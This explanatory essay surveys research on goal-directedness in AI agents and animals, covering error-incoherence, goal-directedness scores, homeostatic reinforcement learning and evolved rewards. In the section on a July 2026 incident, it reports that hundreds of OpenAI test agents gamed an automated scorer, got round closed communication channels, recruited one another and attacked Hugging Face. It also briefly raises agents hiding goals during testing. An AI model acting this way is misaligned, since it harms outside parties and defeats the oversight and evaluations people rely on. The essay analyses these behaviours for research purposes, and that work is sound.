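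In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions, but the effect of size on error-incoherence depended on difficulty. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew, meaning that a larger share of the remaining errors was systematic. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly for hard ones.

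In the bowl experiment, larger networks ended up nearer the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to move towards it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance without affecting bias. If we average four independent answers from the random agent above, its variance falls from 0.48 to 0.12 while its squared bias stays at 0.12, so its error-incoherence falls from 80% to 50%. The researchers confirmed this pattern on GPQA with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. But an agent acting in the world often can't try an action 32 times and take the average. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

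Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Objections to the Hot Mess study

Critics objected that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It also differs from incoherence in decision theory, which means having conflicting preferences. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, and a larger one has 0.1 and 0.2. The larger model has less total error (0.3 instead of 0.8) but higher error-incoherence (67% instead of 50%). A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would score 0%, and a nearly perfect agent would score close to 100% if its rare mistakes were all different.

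The paper acknowledges that a model can make fewer errors while its error-incoherence rises. In the revised blog post, the researchers stress that they are studying what errors look like, not how often they occur. They also call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the results better than a general claim that error-incoherence rises with intelligence. The fall in total error matters at least as much as the kind of error that remains in judging whether agents become more like maximisers. An agent that reaches its target more often is easier to describe as pursuing that target, even if its remaining failures are unpredictable.

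Another objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, where anyone makes more slips. To address this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at a GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning, and its attempts at a SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

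This control rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation for the scatter, but it doesn't show that long reasoning is the cause. A model that gets confused may both reason for longer and give an unusual answer. A question may also have several wrong answers that a long argument can support, but only one that a short argument can. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

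The measure also does not distinguish between different kinds of failure. An agent may forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up a fact it needs, or weigh its aims badly despite having all the relevant information. One critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision and giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for information. If the failure disappears, the agent's aims were probably not the problem. The critic expected forgetting to account for most of the variation in long tasks, but offered no experiment.

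Bias is ambiguous too. When a small network in the bowl experiment consistently stops short of the lowest point, it does so because it can't follow the path, not because it has a different goal. So the experiment doesn't show how quickly a capable agent would lose a wrong goal it had learned in training.

The study's most serious limit is its choice of tasks. Hägele and colleagues believe that what training rewarded did not differ meaningfully from what people wanted on these tasks. Where the two differ, the researchers expect that bias from the badly chosen objective could become the main source of error as models improve. An agent hiding a different goal during testing would also give mostly correct answers, and its few errors might be ordinary scattered mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence about how models failed on difficult tasks with known answers, but weak evidence about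 whether more advanced agents will pursue goals nobody intended.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Error-incoherence describes an agent's failures, but other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness across all of its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does.

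In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. To measure how goal-directed it is towards the cheese, we follow four steps:

1. Choose a utility function for the supposed goal, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This allows for incompetent agents and avoids assuming anything else about them.
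3. Pick the one of these behaviours that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Calculate how much better it predicts the mouse than random guessing does, using the average logarithm of the probability assigned to each move.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score, called its maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

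A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give such a mouse a negative score. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale doesn't affect the score.

The highest possible score increases with the number of decisions. With ten left-or-right choices, it is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. We can therefore read the score as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal, and long tasks can provide more of it than short ones.

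If we don't know the agent's goal, we can search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. The result depends on which functions we allow. If we included Shah's function, any agent whose actions aren't random would get the maximum score. So the method can measure how far an agent acts as if it were maximising utility, but we still have to decide what the agent might plausibly care about.

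### Whether models use the abilities they have

The mouse's score mixes motivation with ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that does its best might find the cheese 80% of the time, and so might a mouse with a perfect sense of smell that doesn't always bother. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model's results with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

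goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if it does badly because they are limited.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2 cm.

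To estimate a model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built by an agent that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. Suppose there are four blocks with heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. A random tower is then 15 cm high on average and a perfect one 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but reaches only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67.

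The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to do so despite random disruptions and distracting extracts from Wikipedia, and to do all of this with blocks of unknown height. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They ran each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

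Goal-directedness was distinct from performance. GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 model were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was their only task, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks. This order also largely matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, which suggests that the test measures a fairly general trait.

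Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, its towers weren't close to the best that its measuring ability allowed. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment, too, an instruction to try hard had an effect that a preferred outcome did not have.

The test measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so these results don't show that the models lacked goals. Developers may have trained them to be brief or to finish quickly, and such an aim would compete with careful measurement. Even an expected utility maximiser could stop after one measurement if it disliked long answers.

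The researchers ran these tests in spring 2025 and left out models that reason at length, because those models often made up the environment's responses. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. Levine reports that by May 2026 they could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. An agent that often gave up partway would fail many of these tasks, so recent agents are probably more persistent. But greater ability alone could also explain the improvement, and telling the two explanations apart would require a test like Everitt's.

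Examining an agent's internal activity could also help to separate its ability from its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes decoding an agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans from this activity. If an agent walks away from its target because it is mistaken about where the target is, its action is still consistent with its goal.

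### The objection that observers choose the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well an observer's model fits the system. In one example, they replace a mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement then reaches the black hole as well as any plan would, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether reaching it is the mouse's goal.

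This example shows that we can test for a goal only in some situations, but it doesn't make the result subjective. To find out whether the mouse sought the black hole, an observer could put the mouse somewhere with an escape route. The same applies to a mouse in a corridor without cheese.

It is harder to decide how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and each description predicts the same run. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by swapping the cheese for nuts or feeding the mouse beforehand, as the outcome devaluation experiments did with rats. But there will always be finer distinctions they haven't tested, such as whether the mouse would accept cheese it could eat only tomorrow.

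Behaviour is also harder to interpret when agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, and there are soon too many possibilities to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that researchers should study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

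Critics are right that a goal-directedness score doesn't belong to an agent alone. But two observers who agree on a candidate goal, the available actions and the situations to test should calculate the same score. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people can still measure it. The objection rules out calling an agent "70% goal-directed" without specifying the goal and the circumstances. It also affects attempts to detect goals inside a network. Researchers usually train a detector on examples of systems with and without goals, so they must first decide which systems count as having goals.

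### Hundreds of agents and a shared goal

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

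The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) reports that many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept it. About 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

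The agents in the Hugging Face incident changed their methods when they met obstacles, as agents with a goal do. When OpenAI shut down an earlier communication channel, agents found another. They divided problems into smaller tasks, shared results and asked one another for help. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

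Goals also passed from one agent to another. One agent became a coordinator and, according to Shivam, issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them to others. The investigators examined the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. If those 30 were a random sample, the true share was probably between about 17% and 48%. Levine stresses that hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from any human.

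Few agents objected to the attack. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, says that many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack went beyond their test, but joined in anyway. An agent quoted in *Brief independent investigation* called the activity malicious and took no part.

The agents may have adopted one another's goals because cooperation helped each of them pass its own test, which would make joining the attack an instrumental goal. Or they may have treated an assignment from another agent much like an instruction from a user, since developers train language models to carry out tasks that they read. Newsbeast's report that agents helped with work outside their own assignments fits the second explanation somewhat better, but an agent might also help others because it expects help in return. Researchers could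 test which explanation is right in a harmless simulation by offering agents a joint task that can't improve their own results. They could also announce that the score no longer counts, in which case agents that cooperate only to raise their score should stop cooperating.

It's hard to say what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators later described large joint projects aimed at the scorer. Either aim could lead to the same break-in, and an agent with either might describe itself as trying to pass. This is Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of how precisely to describe a goal, although these agents, unlike a mouse, left written reasoning as evidence.

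Hägele and colleagues studied separate attempts, whereas the agents in this incident read one another's messages, so the incident may not contradict the prediction that failures in long tasks will be scattered. If 700 agents err independently, their average error has 1/700 of the variance of a single agent's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 30% of the variance remains, however many more agents are added. Communication can create such correlations by spreading one agent's mistake to hundreds of others, but it can also let agents correct one another and keep a project on course. Sohl-Dickstein had suggested that organisations may direct many people towards a more coherent goal than individuals can manage alone, and that groups of AI models might work in the same way.

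The incident shows that AI agents can pursue an unintended goal for days and recruit other agents to it, but not how often they will do so. The 700 agents don't count as 700 independent cases, because they ran in similar conditions and influenced one another. Their persistence also doesn't show that they were expected utility maximisers, since a group of satisficers looking for any solution the scorer would accept could have behaved the same way.

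The Decoder notes that, before this case, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents don't show how often this happens either, because METR collected cases in which something had gone wrong. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, to find out what motives lay behind such behaviour and how training and working conditions produced them.

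## How evolution and individual development produce goals

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took up their goal within hours, some of them from other agents' messages. Animals acquire goals far more slowly, through natural selection over many generations and then through learning within a lifetime. Selection spreads traits that raise fitness, but nearly all organisms have no idea what a descendant is, so they can't have the goal of leaving descendants.

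### Why animals don't want fitness

In the early 1990s the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce. The human taste for sugar is a standard example. Ripe fruit and honey are sweet and rich in energy, and food was often scarce, so people who liked sweetness were better fed and left more children. Sugar was rarely plentiful enough to do harm, so selection did little to limit the taste. Sugar is now cheap, but the taste remains, and many people eat enough sugar to damage their health.

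An animal that wanted only descendants would find it very hard to learn what to do. Eating one berry has a tiny effect on its number of grandchildren, and that effect appears long after the meal, mixed with the effects of thousands of other acts. The berry's sweet taste, however, arrives within a second. Selection could therefore improve animals much more easily by making them like things, such as sweetness, that usually accompanied fitness. Humans can understand fitness and could in principle pursue it, but many use contraception, which suggests that they want sex for its own sake.

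The origin of a goal is therefore distinct from its role in an agent's reasoning. People like sugar because this preference helped their ancestors reproduce, but they don't usually eat cake in order to have descendants. For them, sweetness is a final goal. Even if selection had made animals perfect expected utility maximisers, their utility functions could include sweetness, warmth and company but not fitness.

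### Self-maintenance and the stand-ins for selection

Heylighen traces goals back to the need of living things to maintain themselves. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water, while a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. The animal's cells constantly rebuild their own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. This requires a steady supply of energy and materials, without which the organism dies. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for an organism even if it has no nerves to sense them. A swimming bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls, and by repeating this it reaches the food without any picture of where the food is.

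Campbell's vicarious selectors, such as the taste that puts an animal off a poisonous berry, are imperfect, because some poisonous fruit is sweet. But natural selection removes lineages that regularly make such mistakes, and it has added selectors that correct earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and sight and memory later let animals avoid a thorny bush before it hurt them. In people, the selectors include concepts and social norms. Heylighen describes conscious reflection as a discussion among them, in which a person imagines several futures and adopts one as a goal.

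Heylighen's claim that nothing adds these evaluations up into one utility is harder to assess. An animal can't approach food and flee at the same time, so something must settle the conflict. A fixed order of priority can do this without a common scale, as in the heating robot that opens its vent even on a freezing night. But if an animal accepts a little more danger for each extra hour without food, a common scale of hunger and danger would describe its choices well, whether or not any part of its brain computes one. Heylighen also writes that people choose goals that score high on their value system, which seems to require some overall comparison. His account is a better argument against a stored utility function than against the as-if reading.

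### Reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit

Reinforcement learning theories usually take reward as given and explain how an animal learns to get more of it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived reward from the state of the body. Homeostasis is the regulation of variables such as temperature and blood sugar around a preferred level, called the set point. If hᵢ is the current level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point, the animal's drive is

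D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where H is the whole list of levels, and the constants n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance from the set point. An outcome that changes the body by K gives the reward

r = D(H) − D(H + K),

which is the amount by which it reduces drive.

Take an animal with one regulated variable, energy, and let n = 4 and m = 2. Drive is then the square of the deficit. The same meal, worth 3 units of energy, gives very different rewards:

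| Energy deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 49 | 51 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

In the last row the meal takes the animal 2 units past its set point, so eating it is a punishment.

Other needs also change the value of food. Suppose the animal with an energy deficit of 4 also has a water deficit of 5. Its drive is √(4⁴ + 5⁴) ≈ 29.7 before the meal and √(1⁴ + 5⁴) ≈ 25.0 after it, so the meal's reward is about 4.7, compared with 15 without the water deficit. Keramati and Gutkin point to evidence of such effects in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. The same formula also makes the animal averse to risk. With an energy deficit of 4 and no water deficit, a guaranteed 2 units of food is worth 16 − 4 = 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth only 0.5 × 16 = 8.

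They also proved that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step, the total reward is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change its starting drive D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the starting drive minus the last, so an animal that nearly starved and then ate would get as much reward as one that ate promptly.

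The theory explains some behaviour that simple correction of deficits can't. In one experiment, researchers injected animals with alcohol each day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but this drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do the same, because warming itself early leaves it closer to the set point later.

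In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, although both relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste and other sensations how much an outcome will reduce drive, and learns from that estimate. The sensation stands in for the bodily benefit, as Campbell's selectors stand in for selection. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to overestimate its benefit.

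To model overeating, they added a constant bonus T to the reward for very palatable food. With our squared drive and T = 4, an animal at its set point gets a reward of −1 + 4 = 3 from one extra unit of food, −3 + 4 = 1 from a second, and −5 + 4 = −1 from a third. If it judges one unit at a time, it stops 2 units above its set point.

Keramati and Gutkin mostly support the theory by reproducing known results in simulation, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. But there are signs that the brain does link reward to bodily need. The hormone ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes an even clearer change in value. Rats normally find a strong salt solution unpleasant, but drink large amounts of it when they are short of sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts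 for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to how dopamine responses to salt depend on taste and need.

### Is this a rival to utility maximisation?

The animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model is a utility maximiser. Its utility function is −D, which ranks states of the body by their drive, D, and they prove that the animal minimises expected discounted drive. The value of a meal rises and falls with hunger while the utility of each bodily state stays the same, so the animal looks like a counterexample only if we assign fixed utilities to foods.

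An agent with a set point may still seek more than it needs now. An animal that has just eaten gains nothing from another meal now, but it will be hungry tomorrow and perhaps next winter, so it has a reason to store food and defend the store. How much effort it puts into this depends on how heavily it discounts the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, a deficit 30 days away counts for about 4% as much as a deficit today. The heating robot that keeps its rooms between 18 and 22 degrees stops once they are in that range because it responds only to present readings and treats every temperature within the range as equally good.

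Some researchers who take a biological view still think that a single reward misdescribes animals. In 2024 David Abel and two colleagues criticised three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning: it focuses on modelling environments instead of agents, treats learning as the search for a solution, and assumes that all goals are reward maximisation. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, developed this criticism using evolutionary theory. They object that bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive may work as a condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to trade off against others. They accept that a single reward can accommodate several drives, because a fixed drive function combines them into one number.

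Suppose an animal can forage, which brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, or hide, which brings no food and no risk. If it wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk at or below 1%, its best policy is to forage with 50% probability and otherwise hide. Preferring this mixture to either option alone violates the independence axiom, as the delivery firm's limit on accidents did.

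An experimenter could test whether real animals have strict limits by doubling the food. An animal with a fixed risk budget would still forage half the time, while a maximiser might now forage all the time. Selection may not produce a strict budget, since a lineage that accepted a 1.1% risk in return for much more food would often leave more descendants. A fixed limit may still be a good rough rule for an animal that can't calculate the trade-off.

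Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because nothing ranks grass above or below grasshoppers. This is true, but it compares species, and a grasshopper could still have complete preferences over everything it ever has to choose between. They cite more relevant evidence from neuroscience, where individual dopamine neurons have been found to respond to different features of an outcome. The recordings from monkeys drinking juice suggested one common scale, and these findings complicate that picture.

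### Evolving a reward function in simulation

Simulations can show whether selection would make fitness the reward that an agent learns from. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman created a simulated world whose creatures each inherited two neural networks. One scored how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. Nobody specified what it should favour. The other chose actions, and learning adjusted it to favour actions that raised the score. Creatures with enough energy reproduced, with mutations. Populations that combined evolution with learning generally lasted longer than those with only one.

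*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function as the one that produces the highest average fitness when an agent learns from it in environments drawn from some range. Fitness, F(h), is a function of the agent's life history h. Fitness itself could serve as the reward, but a different reward may lead to higher average fitness.

Their agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners varied between lives. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

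Many of these reward functions produced more fitness than any that depended only on eating, and all of those that did so penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04 per step. But the size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank far more and ate less.

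This is probably because the agent has limited time to learn. If only eating is rewarded, it has to discover by chance that a trip to the water makes a later meal possible. A small penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately. The agent then values water for its own sake, though water is only a means to fitness. If the food disappeared for good, the agent would still prefer to drink, even when drinking could no longer add to its fitness.

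The study also suggests that evolution and learning play different roles. The reward function captures what is the same in every environment, such as the fact that thirst prevents eating, while the agent learns during its life which corner has the water. The result shows that a limited learner can do better with a proxy than with fitness itself. It does not show that natural selection finds such rewards, because the researchers chose to build the rewards from hunger and thirst and searched exhaustively through a small set of them.

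Selection can also produce useful behaviour in agents that receive no reward. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes simulations in which small controllers, each with at most 20 adjustable numbers, took turns steering a simulated body. Each controller's lifetime ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when it ended, a mutated copy of a living controller replaced it. No controller could sense its remaining lifetime or how often it had been copied. In one world, the share of time spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. In another, selection favoured controllers that constantly pushed the body backward, which kept it near the food without using any sensors. Shkolnikov had not intended this solution.

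He then swapped the left and right food sensors, essentially the test Levine proposed for a thermostat. Controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food, while evolving populations found a new way to reach it because better controllers replaced the old ones. Shkolnikov calls the result a drive, but by this test no individual controller had the goal of reaching food.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

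Animals develop new goals in addition to those they inherit. A light that regularly comes before food becomes attractive to an animal, and money becomes attractive to a person who has spent it. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by proposing that the value of an outcome spreads to whatever predicts it.

Animals may also have to learn how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state. Bernard Balleine, Anthony Dickinson and others studied rats that had learned to press a lever for food when they weren't very hungry. When the experimenters later made the rats hungry, they pressed more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. This conflicts with a simple reading of the homeostatic formula, in which a growing deficit immediately makes food worth more effort. The rats without that experience had still eaten the food in training, so they presumably knew something about how filling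 it was, but they hadn't learned how good it was when they were hungry. An animal can therefore need experience before a drive directs it towards a particular goal.

Singh and colleagues cite evidence that animals explore and play without having learned to associate these activities with food or other biological needs. They suggest that evolution made exploration and play rewarding in themselves because these activities helped animals reproduce.

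### Curiosity and goals that agents set themselves

In the simplest theory of curiosity, an agent gets reward for observations it failed to predict. Such an agent could watch television static indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable. In another theory, the agent gets reward for learning progress, the fall in its prediction error over time. Suppose an infant's error stays at 0.50 for static and 0.01 for a familiar toy, but falls from 0.40 to 0.30 for a new rattle. Learning progress is 0 for the static and the toy and 0.10 for the rattle, so the infant plays with the rattle until there is little left to learn from it.

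Infants behave somewhat like this. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that seven- and eight-month-olds were most likely to look away from sequences of events that were very predictable or very surprising. This is consistent with infants preferring what they can learn from, though they might also look away from something because it is too complicated to follow. Learning progress can't fully explain curiosity in animals, because mice will work for varied sights and sounds, and their interest lasts, or even grows, after they are familiar with how these are produced.

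Other theories reward an agent for gaining control over what it experiences. In one algorithm, DIAYN, an agent practises a set of skills, each with a label z. Its reward for taking action a in situation s is

ln q(z | s) − ln π(a | s, z),

where q is a second network's estimate of which skill the agent is using, and π is the probability with which that skill chooses the action. The first term is high when the situation makes the skill easy to recognise. It is −0.11 if q gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, and −2.30 if q gives it 0.1. The second term rewards varied actions within a skill. The agent thus develops distinct ways of behaving without a designer choosing any of them, although the designer still chose the rule that rewards their being distinct.

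Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, compared agents trained with 20 such rewards to real fruit flies in both behaviour and brain activity. Researchers had recorded the real flies' brain activity while the flies walked on a ball in the dark with their heads fixed. Activity in one brain region predicted, somewhat better than chance, whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues trained the agents in a simulated fly body without food, tasks or data from real flies. Every tenth of a second, an agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. After training, Kutscher and colleagues put each agent on a simulated ball.

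Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. Two of the others produced agents whose future turns were at least about as predictable as the flies':

| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| NGU, a curiosity method | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. DIAYN's turns were too predictable, but the ratio between its two figures is about 1.10, the same as the flies'. NGU's ratio is just below 1, so its internal activity carried no extra information about future turns. DIAYN also came closest to matching the differences among individual flies, some of which strongly favour one direction.

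The comparison counts against many of the other rewards, at least as these researchers implemented them, but it doesn't establish that flies seek distinguishable skills. Each simulated fly kept one skill for its whole 30-minute test, which helps produce lasting differences between individuals. Two controls weaken this explanation, because another skill-learning method and an untrained version of DIAYN followed the same schedule and showed much less variety. But evolution could also have given flies different turning habits directly, without any process like DIAYN's training. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may have one fairly fixed strategy while the population covers many. In that case, DIAYN's objective would describe what selection produced across flies, and no single fly would need to have it as a goal.

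### Whether a real goal needs a living body

Curiosity algorithms let an agent choose what to practise, but engineers still write the reward. Supporters of the enactive view see this as an important difference from animals. They treat perception and thought as parts of an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) explain that, on this view, things matter to an organism because they help or threaten its continued existence. Richard Sutton also proposed the reward hypothesis.

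Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. A program that learns from labelled pictures meets neither condition, because people supply the labels and check its answers. An agent that learns to predict its future reward can judge how well it is doing, but only by a standard that its designer chose.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that even evolution doesn't fully explain how a standard can belong to an agent. Homeostatic theories derive rewards from set points and set points from evolution, but evolution needs organisms that already survive and reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon propose that the explanation ends with a system that physically maintains itself. A candle flame doesn't qualify, because it uses up the wax that keeps it burning. Their minimal example has two chemical processes, one that makes catalysts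 and one that builds a container around them. The container keeps the catalysts together, and the catalysts help rebuild the container after damage. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting, whether or not anyone assigns it a goal. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they haven't shown how this leads to the goals of an animal with a brain. Heylighen also ties inherent values to self-maintenance, and concludes that current AI systems don't have them.

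Functionalists hold that something is a goal because of how it guides behaviour, so they would reply that neither its origin nor the agent's body matters. Animals didn't choose their standards either. Selection gave people a taste for sugar, as an engineer might give a robot a preference for warm rooms. If the robot's standard is borrowed, it is unclear why the human one isn't. Goals can also work against self-maintenance. A honeybee dies after stinging an intruder, and people have starved themselves for political causes.

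An enactivist can answer that selection worked through the survival of the animal's own ancestors, while the robot's preference has no such connection to the robot's survival. The bee's sting also protects a colony that maintains itself. The hunger striker is harder to explain this way, unless self-maintenance includes preserving a person's identity or way of life. But self-maintenance in that broader sense doesn't clearly require a metabolism, so an AI agent that preserved its own commitments might count as maintaining itself.

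The two sides partly disagree about what "goal" should mean. If a goal is an outcome that an agent steers towards despite obstacles, a living body isn't necessary, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no living body and kept finding new routes when OpenAI closed old ones. If having a goal also requires that success or failure matters to the agent, steering alone doesn't show that an agent has one. If engineers gave the heating robot the ability to repair its own parts and find its own fuel, an enactivist might say that it had begun to have something at stake, even though it could keep the house warm in the same way as before.

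## Goals learned by reinforcement-learning agents with a known reward

Engineers who train an agent to play a simple video game choose the reward themselves, whereas biologists have to infer what evolution and experience rewarded in an animal. The engineers can then move the rewarded object after training and see whether the agent still goes to it. In several experiments, the agent still navigated competently but went somewhere else.

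### How reward changes an agent

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and two weights control its choice. The weight w_coin pulls it towards the side with the coin, and w_right pulls it to the right wherever the coin is. The agent goes right with probability

p = σ(w_coin × c + w_right),

where c is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

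Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. The coin is on the right, the agent happens to go right, and it earns a reward of 10. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, then changes each weight by

learning rate × reward × slope,

where the slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with that weight. Here the slope is 1 − p = 0.5 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. The next time the coin is on the right, the agent goes right with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

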